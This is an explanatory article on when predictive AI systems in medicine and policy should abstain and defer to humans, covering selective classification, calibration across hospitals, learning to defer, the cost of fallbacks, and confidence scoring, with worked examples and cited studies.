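# When an AI system should withhold an answer: abstention across populations and settings

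## What abstention is and why a model's reliability depends on where it is used

A predictive system abstains when it gives no prediction or recommendation for a case and passes it to a fallback, which may be a person, the policy already in force, or the collection of new evidence. For example, a mortality model in an intensive care unit might estimate the risk for most patients and refer the rest to a doctor without an estimate. Machine learning researchers study abstention under the names selective prediction, selective classification and the reject option. Economists reached a similar idea through evaluating social programmes, where a researcher may report an effect for some populations and decline to report one for others.

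Abstaining helps only if the system abstains on the right cases, so someone has to know where it is unreliable. Reliability varies by setting, meaning the place, period or institution in which the system operates. A model can be right far more often in one hospital, country or language than in another, even when its stated confidence is the same.

### The parts of an abstention rule

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes a selective predictor as a pair (f, g). An ordinary model f turns an input x into an answer, and a selection function g returns 1 to use the answer or 0 to abstain. In practice, g usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the system answers "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray if the model's confidence in that label is 0.91, but sends the X-ray to a radiologist if the confidence is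 0.63.

Coverage and selective risk describe how the pair performs. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, E[g(x)]. If it answers 800 cases in 1,000, coverage is 0.80. Selective risk is the average loss on those answered cases, E[loss × g(x)] / E[g(x)]. If 40 of the 800 answers are wrong and each error has a loss of 1, selective risk is 0.05. Varying the threshold traces the risk-coverage curve, which gives the selective risk at each level of coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured points on such a curve for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Of the images it answered, their network got about 6.5% wrong at full coverage, 4.9% at 96% coverage, and 0.9% at 79% coverage.

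The E in both formulas is an average over some distribution of cases, so coverage and selective risk depend on that distribution as well as on the pair (f, g). A curve that an engineer measures on one hospital's patients describes performance at that hospital, and the engineer needs a further argument before applying it to another hospital.

The oldest work in the field avoids this difficulty because, as El-Yaniv and Wiener note, it assumes the underlying distributions are fully known. C. K. Chow studied the reject option in 1957 and returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives an optimum rejection rule and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. Under Chow's rule, abstaining carries a fixed penalty, in the same units as the loss from an error, and the system answers only when the expected loss from answering is no higher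 than that penalty.

Someone who does not know the distributions has to rely on the model's own probabilities, so calibration matters. If a model is calibrated, about one in five patients given a 20% risk of death die, and about nine in ten answers given a confidence of 0.90 are right. A model is calibrated within a setting if its probabilities match the outcomes in that setting alone. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) calls a model "strongly calibrated" only if it is calibrated in every possible subgroup, and notes that much of the research has considered only a small set of subgroups chosen in advance.

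### Two hospitals, one confidence score

Suppose one model serves two hospitals and assigns a confidence of 0.90 to every case. Hospital A supplies 80% of the cases, and the model is right on 95% of them. Hospital B supplies the other 20%, and the model is right on 70% of those.

| | Cases | Stated confidence | Correct | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 0.90 | 760 | 40 | 0.95 |
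| Hospital B | 200 | 0.90 | 140 | 60 | 0.70 |
| Both | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 100 | 0.90 |

The model is underconfident by 5 points in hospital A and overconfident by 20 points in hospital B. The gaps cancel in the pooled records because A sends four times as many cases as B, whose gap is four times as large. Pooled accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90, which equals the stated confidence, so an auditor with only the pooled records would find perfect calibration.

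No confidence threshold can separate the two hospitals. The system answers every case at any threshold up to 0.90, with a selective risk of 0.10, and answers none above that, so the risk-coverage curve is a single point. A much better rule is to answer in A and abstain in B. This gives a coverage of 0.80 and a selective risk of 0.05, and the 200 cases the system abstains on include 60 of the 100 errors. But g needs the hospital's name as an input to apply this rule, because the score contains no information about it.

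Recalibrating the pooled scores would not help either. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that the usual monotone corrections change the scores but keep their order, so they cannot move a bad case below a good one. Here the pooled scores are already calibrated, and any such correction would still give every case scored 0.90 the same new score. Recalibrating each hospital separately changes 0.90 to 0.95 in A and 0.70 in B, after which any threshold between those values works. This requires cases from hospital B with known outcomes.

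Real models give a range of confidence scores, and the same arithmetic applies at each score. Among all cases with confidence c, let w_s be the share that comes from setting s and a_s the model's accuracy on those cases. Calibration in the pool requires only that the sum of w_s × a_s over the settings equals c. With two or more settings, many sets of accuracies satisfy this equation besides the one in which every a_s equals c.

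*Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* (2025) reports that prediction models often perform differently across medical centres, especially in calibration, and warns against generalising from a single centre.

You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, observed the cancellation directly in 106,488 intensive care records from 82 US hospitals. They used conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible outcomes and aims to include the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. (That literature calls the achieved rate "coverage", which is different from the share of cases answered.) They set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement on record. In pooled test data, this brought the worse-served group closer to the 90% target by 1.9, 1.2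 and 0.3 percentage points for the three models they tried. When they scored each hospital separately, all three gains shrank, and the smallest became a loss. For the other two models, most of the shrinkage came from cancellation, because pooling had let a shortfall at one hospital offset an excess at another. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, since the 0.3-point gain was within sampling error. But the paper also constructs populations in which pooled and within-hospital scoring rank two methods in opposite orders with no sampling noise at all.

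Errors can also offset each other across different kinds of patient. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used public synthetic data to audit a score of the type that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. They detected no overall error, but when they grouped patients by predictors of illness, they found that the score understated illness in the sickest groups and overstated it in the others. Two chest X-ray classifiers also had offsetting errors, even after recalibration.

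### Two kinds of shift

A model can lose accuracy in a new setting because different cases arrive or because like cases turn out differently.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Suppose a hospital whose patients are mostly in their eighties adopts a model trained mostly on middle-aged patients. An 85-year-old with given test results has the same risk there as where the model was trained, but the model's overall error rate may still rise if it was always less accurate for patients of that age.

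Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, after a hospital adopts a better treatment for sepsis, patients are less likely to die than patients with nearly identical records were last year. Unlike covariate shift, which appears in the inputs before anyone knows the outcomes, concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged.

The type of shift depends partly on what the record contains. If hospital B's share grows from 20% to 50%, pooled accuracy drops to 0.825 while the stated confidence stays at 0.90. This is covariate shift if the hospital's name is among the inputs, because accuracy within each hospital has not changed. If the name is missing and nothing else in the record distinguishes the hospitals, it is concept shift, because the outcomes associated with the same inputs have changed.

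Modenesi and colleagues similarly distinguish two sources of a gap between demographic groups. One group may be concentrated where the model errs for everybody, or the model may err differently for members of the two groups who are otherwise alike. They found both in the care-management data. Black patients were over-represented among the patients whose illness the score understated, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within that set. Reweighting the cases could account for the over-representation but would not change the remaining gap.

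### From predictions to policies

A wrong answer is harder to spot when a system advises on what to do. A policy recommendation names an action for a group, such as offering job training to unemployed adults under 25. It rests on a treatment effect, the difference between the outcome with the action and the outcome without it. If mean monthly income would be $220 with the training and $200 without, the average treatment effect is $20. Nobody can observe both incomes for the same person, so researchers estimate the effect by comparing groups, ideally in a randomised trial. An auditor can check a mortality model's predictions against what happened to each patient, but can't check an estimated effect person by person.

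Economists therefore tend to judge a rule by its regret, which is its loss minus the loss of the best rule in a stated comparison class. If the best programme on offer would raise mean income by $20 and a planner picks one that raises it by $5, the regret is $15. A rule's regret depends on the comparison class. In the two-hospital example, with the same penalty for abstaining, answering every case can have zero regret among confidence thresholds but positive regret among rules that use the hospital's name.

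Charles Manski did much to develop the use of regret for choosing treatments under uncertainty. His *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) traces this work to a 2000 paper, which connected policy choice to problems in which even unlimited data would leave an effect undetermined, and a 2004 paper, which added the imprecision of finite samples. Manski favours minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest.

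Manski also criticizes researchers for prizing internal validity, the credibility of findings for the population they studied, and leaving external validity to remarks in the discussion section. External validity is the credibility of extending a finding to the population that a policy will affect. In economists' terms, the trouble with hospital B is a lack of external validity. Manski's planner, though, cannot abstain, but may split a population between two treatments.

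Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025) supplied that option in *Evidence aggregation with ignorance in mind*. They cite Chow's 1970 paper and connect the reject option to treatment-effect heterogeneity, the variation in an effect between people and places. They apply their framework to the Graduation programme, an anti-poverty package of assets, training, savings accounts and short-term cash that researchers tested in six countries. The problem is to decide, for example, whether evidence on widows in Pakistan can inform a decision about job seekers in Peru. The framework sorts participants into 796 types by personal traits and study site, and predicts effects for the types that a simple model describes well. The remaining types, about 15% of observations, form what the paper calls the basin of ignorance, where the framework gives no prediction and more evidence is needed.

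### Three reasons to abstain

A system has reason to abstain when the leading answers are nearly tied, when the model fits the group in question poorly, or when there are no data on that group. The available tools differ in which of these problems they were designed to handle.

Near ties arise when outcomes overlap, as when some patients with the same record die and others live. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that more training data will not resolve them. The problem may be that the record lacks a relevant measurement. Confidence scores are designed for this situation. With two possible outcomes, the larger probability falls towards one half as the outcomes become equally likely, so the system can abstain when that probability is below a threshold.

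Bad fit means that the true relation lies outside the class of models being considered, as when an analyst fits a straight boundary to a curved one. Hendrickx and colleagues group near ties and bad fit as "ambiguity rejection" because more data fixes neither. Near ties get low confidence scores, but errors from bad fit can get high ones. For example, a linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from its own boundary, even in regions where the true boundary bends away. The model at Hospital B can also be confident when it is wrong.

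The economic framework is designed to detect where a simple model fits badly. For each type, Breza and colleagues compare the simple model's prediction with an estimate from that type's own data, and check whether the gap is larger than sampling noise would explain. In their main example, they need at least two observations of every type because one is not enough to estimate the noise.

That requirement makes the absence of data the hardest of the three. Without outcomes from a group, we have no separate estimate to compare with the model's prediction, and the confidence score is itself an extrapolation. Rabanser warns that when the data shift, a system that relies on such scores may abstain too often or answer cases far from anything in its training data.

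The usual remedy is "novelty rejection", which abstains on inputs unlike those in the training set. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) lists a shift between training and deployment among its causes. Novelty rejection partly works for covariate shift. Under concept shift, however, the inputs can look familiar, and a detector that measures distance from the training data will accept them. Such a detector can also reject patients who look unusual, even though the model may do well on them.

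Suppose hospital C starts using the model, and the model also gives every case there a confidence of 0.90. Its accuracy at C could be 0.95, as at A, or 0.70, as at B, or lower than both. The records from A and B are equally consistent with each of these possibilities.

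## Pricing an abstention by what happens next

The price of an abstention is the cost of whatever happens to the case next. Chow's rule converts that price into a confidence threshold.

### From a price to a threshold

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and an abstention has a loss of c. For a given case, let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the system should answer only if 1 − p ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c. Total expected loss is a sum over cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss in each case also minimizes the total.

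An abstention loss of c = 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.8, as in the earlier chest X-ray example. The expected loss from answering is 0.09 when p is 0.91, so the system should answer, and 0.37 when p is 0.63, so it should abstain. If an error has a loss of L instead of 1, the threshold is 1 − c/L, so it depends only on the ratio of the two losses.

With two possible answers, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so giving it never has an expected loss above 0.5. If the penalty for abstaining is higher than that, the system should never abstain. This is why work on the two-class problem assumes a penalty between 0 and 0.5, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) notes. With ten possible answers, the limit is 0.9.

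Some errors are often more harmful than others. Suppose a missed pneumonia has a loss of 5, a needless course of antibiotics has a loss of 1, and an abstention still has a loss of 0.2. If the probability of pneumonia is q, the expected loss is 5q for answering "no pneumonia" and 1 − q for answering "pneumonia". The system should then say "no pneumonia" when q is at most 0.04, say "pneumonia" when q is at least 0.8, and abstain in between. It abstains on a patient with a 10% risk, even though "no pneumonia" would be right 90% of the time.

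These calculations require the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The two-hospital example has the same problem. When the loss for abstaining is set at 0.20, the system answers every case, which is the right choice in hospital A. In hospital B, each answer has an expected loss of 0.30, so over 200 cases the expected loss is 20 higher than if the system had abstained on all of them.

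### Three ways to state the problem

People who run a system often can't say how much to penalize an abstention, but they may be able to set a target. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's fixed penalty with two alternatives. The first caps the selective risk and answers as many cases as the cap allows. The second sets a minimum coverage and makes the selective risk as low as possible while answering that share of cases. A minimum coverage is equivalent to a maximum abstention rate, so it suits systems whose fallback can process only so many cases and where nobody can set a precise penalty for each one.

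An earlier version of the paper, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), reported a proof that all three problems lead to the same prediction strategy. In each, the system answers the cases with the lowest expected loss, up to some threshold. For cases exactly at the threshold, it may need to choose at random whether to answer.

Suppose an engineer has recalibrated the scores to 0.95 in hospital A and 0.70 in hospital B. An abstention price of 0.2, a cap of 0.05 on selective risk and a minimum coverage of 0.80 each lead the system to answer A's 800 cases and abstain on B's 200. If the cap rises to 0.06, the system can also answer about 33 of B's cases, chosen at random. This corresponds to an abstention price of 0.30, where answering and abstaining in B have the same expected loss.

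These three numbers lead to the same behavior only for one population. If B's share of cases grows from 20% to 50%, the system still answers only in A under the price of 0.2 or the cap of 0.05, and coverage falls to 0.50. Under the minimum coverage of 0.80, it has to answer 60% of B's cases, and selective risk rises from 0.05 to about 0.14. The price can carry over to a new mix of cases if the fallback stays the same, because it is set for a single case and its fallback. The cap and the minimum coverage are limits on population averages, so someone has to reconsider them when the population changes.

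### What goes into the price

The price of an abstention is the fallback's expected loss on the case plus the cost of delay and labour, all measured in the same units as the loss from an error. It can therefore differ between settings that use the same model. The numbers below are invented, and any error counts as a loss of 1.

| Fallback | Expected loss from its errors | Delay and labour | Price | Confidence needed to answer |
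|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist on site | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Junior doctor on site | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Specialist a week away | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

If the system's true probability of being right is 0.75, it should abstain at the first two sites and answer at the third. A single threshold for all three would lead to the wrong decision at one or more of them, even if the system were perfectly calibrated at every site.

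Real fallbacks differ this much. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* compared a model with clinicians on 100 fetal scans, half of which showed a missing corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Junior clinicians were right on 90.1% and senior clinicians on 96.8%, while the model averaged 97%. On those figures, passing a scan to a junior clinician leads to about 0.10 errors on average, and passing it to a senior one leads to about 0.03. Far fewer than half of the scans in ordinary screening would be abnormal, so the error rates there could differ.

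A fallback can also be quite poor in absolute terms. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation, physicians working without AI had a correct diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations (65%), compared with 105 of 140 (75%) for those working with it. If a system withheld its help in consultations like these, the expected loss from the fallback's errors alone would be about 0.35 per abstention.

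Average human accuracy may also overstate how well people handle the cases a system passes on, because those cases tend to be hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, where the task was to say whether an animal was present. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of a labelled set. The researchers then recruited 198 people online and showed them 80 images on which the model had deferred. With no message about the model, these participants were right 58.4% of the time. Some of that drop has other causes, since these were different people and the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was right on exactly half. But someone who used the volunteers' average error rate, about 0.04, for these abstentions would have underestimated the participants'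 error rate by a factor of ten.

The fallback does not have to be a person. Breza and colleagues use further research as the fallback and interpret the penalty for abstaining as the variance of the new evidence. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a small bonus for declining to assign a treatment.

### Learning to defer

If the fallback is better at some cases than others, a single price is too crude even within one hospital. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which replaces the constant price with the decision-maker's own loss on each case, plus any fixed fee. The paper proved that this reduces to the constant-price version when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case. In its example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment, so under a constant price it would pass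 those cases to the doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

The researchers tested the idea on a dataset about criminal reoffending and another about patients' health. A second classifier with extra information stood in for the human decision-maker, a judge or doctor. In one scenario, they made this classifier unreliable by flipping its answers 30% of the time for younger defendants or for male patients. Although this simulated decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, the best combination of the two beat either one alone, because the system learned to defer more often on the group where the decision-maker was reliable. At each deferral rate, the system was also more accurate than one trained with a constant penalty for deferring. Thresholds on the confidence score could not achieve this, for the same reason as in the two-hospital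 example.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, applied deferral to medical images with a system called CoDoC. It leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses only that model's confidence score. From past cases with a known diagnosis, it estimates how well the model and the clinicians each do at every score, and it defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do better. The largest test used past mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two people normally read each mammogram there, with a third opinion if needed. CoDoC, deferring some cases to that process, caught 68.3% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the process alone, and correctly cleared 96.9% of women without cancer, compared with 96.1%. The number of human readings per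 case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

Other studies report similar savings in labour. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a decision model for liver scarring that cut the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7% to 92.0%. The radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model at early scarring. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. For fluid around the lungs, this reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with no loss in F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

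CoDoC also gives some evidence about moving a system between populations. The mammography model became less accurate on a US population not seen in training. After the researchers refitted the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, 139 of them with cancer, CoDoC caught 6.9 percentage points more cancers than the single human reader, with a wide confidence interval of 0.4 to 13.2 points. They report that even 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. In the English data, however, the model's score captured only part of the relevant information. For women over 70, the model raised more false alarms than the reader. CoDoC deferred on these women more often, without knowing their ages, and recovered much of the loss, but still did not outperform the reader.

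All these gains required local cases with both the true diagnosis and the clinicians' opinions on record. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists this requirement as a limitation of its theory, which assumes labelled examples with observed expert outputs and a fixed deployment distribution. Anyone who has such records can also check the model's calibration directly. Learning to defer therefore makes better use of local data but still requires them, and hospital C has no such data.

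### How people do when they know that the model abstained

The CoDoC results came from clinicians' past readings, made without any message that a model had declined to answer, so Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. Using such readings to estimate the fallback's loss assumes that people work the same way after being told of an abstention, and two experiments suggest that they don't.

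In the wildlife study, Bondi and colleagues varied what people saw beside each image. Accuracy rose from 58.4% with no message to 61.9% when the message said only that the model had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated more because they inferred the image was hard. Showing the model's prediction made people less accurate on average. On images the model had got wrong, accuracy fell to 41.9% when people saw only its prediction, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

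Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less favourable effect among 259 US clinicians. The participants read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. They worked through three cases without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all of the model's predictions or a version that replaced the wrong ones with the words "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to choose what to withhold, so the abstention rule was much better than any real one. It withheld every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it withheld were right.

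| Decisions where the model was wrong or abstained | Accuracy | Needed treatments missed | Needless treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions removed the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The difference in accuracy, 55% versus 62%, could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the disease was absent, although all of them had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. The clinicians could also see the model's predictions for the other diseases, which may have drawn their attention away from the disease with the withheld prediction. Neither explanation would apply to the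 wildlife study, which had only one question per image.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or loss of interest may explain some of the difference. In an exploratory comparison, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. However, the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

The clinicians' error rate on these decisions was 0.38 unaided and 0.45 after an abstention. If that difference is real, a designer who based the penalty for abstaining on their unaided decisions would have set it too low. The shortfall would be larger if a missed treatment does more harm than a needless one, which Jabbour and colleagues think may be true of this condition.

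### When reviewers are scarce

Abstentions also draw on the same limited reviewer time. The simplest response is to cap how many cases the system may refer to reviewers. Bondi and colleagues chose a deferral rate of 1%, which would leave people about 1,000 images a month to check instead of 109,000, or at most about 3 hours of work instead of 302.

A fixed limit ignores how busy the reviewers are. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived the best rule for cases that wait in a queue. The system should defer when the expected cost of an error exceeds the reviewer's fee plus the extra future cost of making the queue one case longer. This is Chow's rule with a deferral cost that changes with the queue. For example, suppose an error costs 1, a review costs 0.10, each waiting case costs 0.01 per round, and the reviewer has an even chance of finishing a case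 in each round. If no further cases are due, deferring costs 0.11 when the queue is empty and 0.29 when nine cases are waiting, so the confidence needed to answer drops from 0.89 to 0.71. If more cases are due, deferring costs more because the longer queue delays them too.

Their system has to learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It gets feedback on an answer only if it defers the case, and only after a reviewer has dealt with it. If it overestimates accuracy at one confidence level, it will stop deferring those cases and get no feedback to correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore uses the lowest accuracy that its evidence allows, which makes it defer often at first. In tests on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account mattered a great deal whenever reviewers could not keep up. But the analysis assumes that experts are always right and that accuracy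 depends only on the confidence level. If hospitals A and B shared such a system, it would learn only their pooled accuracy.

Reviewers also get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50. They simulated reviewers whose accuracy rises during a warm-up and then declines, in one case from 80% to a peak of 95% and then towards 50%. If fatigue works this way, an abstention rule that sends reviewers too many cases makes abstaining less worthwhile, because their answers become less accurate. The paper's method counts the cases already sent to the reviewer and keeps the total between a lower and an upper limit. It was more accurate than methods with a fixed deferral rule at the same coverage. Since the reviewers were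 simulated, the result shows only what a system could gain if fatigue follows the assumed curve, and a hospital would still need to measure its own staff.

Staffing also changes with the time of day. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for clinicians who are available only during their shifts and for accuracy that drifts. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) distinguishes a long-run limit on each reviewer from an overall budget. A system can meet a budget by sending every case to one cheap and accurate reviewer, but individual limits prevent this. When several hospitals share a pool of reviewers, a rush of abstentions at one leaves less reviewer time for the others, which makes abstaining less worthwhile there.

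### When the fallback is worse than the model

If the fallback has a higher expected loss on a case than the model does, abstaining makes things worse, even when it is free and immediate. But a fallback that is worse on average may still be better on some cases, as in the tuberculosis part of the CoDoC study. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half of them for testing. Radiologists and five commercial AI systems had each judged which people needed a laboratory test. All five systems outperformed the radiologists, but deferring to the radiologists still improved three systems, raising the share of people without tuberculosis whom they correctly cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points. Deferral did not improve the two strongest systems.

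The researchers then checked whether a better deferral rule could have helped those two. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of the confidence score and fitted it to the test data itself, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on that score could achieve. The limit was very close to the performance of the AI alone. A rule that used more than the score might still find cases that the radiologists read better than the AI.

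The fallback may also be worse for only one group. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some patients, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often on those patients. The lower abstention rate would then protect them, but an auditor who compared only the rates could mistake it for neglect.

If there is no reviewer, a patient may be sent home when the system abstains. Abstaining then has the same consequences as answering "no pneumonia". A calibrated model's best answer has an expected loss no higher than that of "no pneumonia", so the system gains nothing by abstaining. An uncalibrated model could do worse than sending everyone home.

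The price also determines how much we need to know about the model's accuracy in a new setting. At hospital C, that accuracy is unknown. If a specialist is on site and the price is 0.10, the model should answer only if its accuracy is at least 0.90, so C would have to establish that it resembles A. If the specialist is a week away and the price is 0.35, accuracies of 0.95 and 0.70 both justify answering, so C only has to rule out an accuracy below 0.65.

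## Scoring confidence and setting the threshold

An engineer can convert the penalty for abstaining directly into a confidence threshold only if the model's probabilities match how often it is correct. If they don't, the engineer can still set a threshold by checking the model's answers against cases with known outcomes. The confidence score then only has to rank likely errors below likely correct answers.

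### The procedure

1. Train the model and freeze it.
2. Choose a confidence score.
3. Hold out labelled cases that played no part in the first two steps. These are the calibration cases.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the calibration cases support an error rate within the target.
5. State what the guarantee limits, how sure it is, and which population it covers.

The steps need separate data because a model or score looks better on the cases used to build it. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) split the CIFAR-10 photographs this way. It used 45,000 images to train the network and another 2,000 to choose which saved version to keep. It then used two sets of 1,000 to build the scores and list candidate thresholds, a further 1,000 to choose among those thresholds, and 10,000 to test the result. The network classified 92.9% of the test images correctly. Since this was a single network trained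 once, small differences between its scores mean little.

### What each score measures

The most common score is the highest class probability, the probability the model gives to its own answer. Two related scores are entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and the margin between the top two probabilities. These scores can differ on which case the model should answer first. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) gives the example of two images with class probabilities of (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) and (0.55, 0.23, 0.22). The first has the higher top probability, but the second has the wider margin, 0.32 against 0.21.

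*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) proves that the highest class probability gives the best possible ranking if it equals the true chance of being right for every input. Neural networks rarely meet this condition. On one set of 1,000 images, Gogulapati's network had an average confidence of 98.1% and an accuracy of 92.4%. Its ranking was still good, since the 5,000 test images with the highest confidence included only 8 of its 708 errors. The score fails when the model gives a wrong answer high confidence, which can happen where the model fits the data badly.

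Disagreement among several models measures how much an answer depends on random differences in training. An engineer trains perhaps five networks from different random starting points, and the system abstains when their answers differ. This multiplies the computation needed, so researchers have looked for methods that train only one network. Rabanser compares versions of a network saved during a single training run. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Geifman and El-Yaniv found it much worse than the highest class probability on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the system answered 60% of images, the error rate was over 20% with dropout and 10% with the highest class probability. Even separate networks can fail, because networks trained on the same unrepresentative data may all make the same mistake.

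Distance from the training data measures how unfamiliar a case is, as in novelty rejection. The usual method compares the network's internal representation of the case with its representations of training cases. Because unfamiliar cases are not always the ones a model gets wrong, Heng and Soh measure one distance to training cases the model got right and another to those it got wrong, and give higher confidence to cases closer to the ones it got right. This method needs a reasonable number of training errors, but a network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few.

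A separately trained selector is a second model that predicts whether the first is right. It can use information that the confidence score lacks, such as the hospital's name. But it has to learn from the first model's errors, which are rare if that model is accurate. Gogulapati fitted a simple selector that combined the highest class probability, entropy and distance, using 1,000 images, only 76 of which the network had got wrong. Other designs, such as SelectiveNet, train the selector and the classifier together, so they can't be used with a model that can't be retrained.

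The table shows how many errors each of Gogulapati's scores let through when the system answered a fixed number of the 10,000 test images.

| Score | Errors in 5,000 answers | Errors in 8,000 answers | Errors in 9,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 8 | 98 | 283 |
| Entropy | 8 | 98 | 281 |
| Distance | 48 | 269 | 461 |
| Selector combining all three | 34 | 171 | 286 |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, mostly among the cases the system would answer first. Gogulapati suggests, but did not test, that the network's most confident answers have nearly equal probabilities, so noise in the distance can reorder them. The selector still estimated error probabilities about as accurately as a version without distance.

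Heng and Soh report the opposite result for distance. Their scores, some of which combine distance with the model's own outputs, outperformed existing scores on image and language tasks under covariate shift. The two results are compatible because Gogulapati used a cruder distance measure and had no shifted images. Distance may add little on familiar cases, where confidence already works well, and more when the inputs change.

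### The gap between real and ideal selectors

An ideal selector would answer every case that the model gets right before any that it gets wrong. With a model of accuracy a, it would make no errors at any coverage up to a, and at a higher coverage c its accuracy would be a/c. Gogulapati's network could in principle have answered 9,000 test images without an error. The 9,000 predictions with the lowest entropy included 281 errors, which put their accuracy 3.1 percentage points below the ideal.

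Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, break this gap into five causes and show that it is at most their sum. Two of them are near ties and bad fit, which are also reasons to abstain. The other three are:

- **Ranking error:** the score puts cases in the wrong order.
- **Sampling noise:** the engineer has a limited number of cases on which to estimate the threshold and the accuracy.
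- **Imperfect training and shift:** the training algorithm stops short of the best fit, or the cases change after training.

The causes of the gap overlap, so the breakdown can't assign each one a unique share. For example, a larger model often both fits and ranks better.

Monotone recalibration keeps the cases in the same order, so it cannot reduce ranking error or narrow the gap. Rabanser and Papernot say it reduces bad fit, but they define that term by the model's answers, which it does not change. Recalibration is still useful for Chow's rule, but a threshold set on labelled cases moves with the scores, so the system withholds the same answers as before.

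Some other forms of recalibration do change the order of cases. Temperature scaling, the most widely used, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. With three or more classes this can reorder cases, but usually only slightly. Histogram binning gives every score within a range the same new value, so the system can only choose among the tied cases at random, which makes the ranking worse.

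Rabanser and Papernot tested four scoring methods with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling improved calibration for every network but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five networks narrowed the gap the most. In other tests, the gap was smaller for more powerful networks and larger for images whose labels people disagreed about. To detect ranking error, Rabanser and Papernot suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If it predicts them better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking can still improve.

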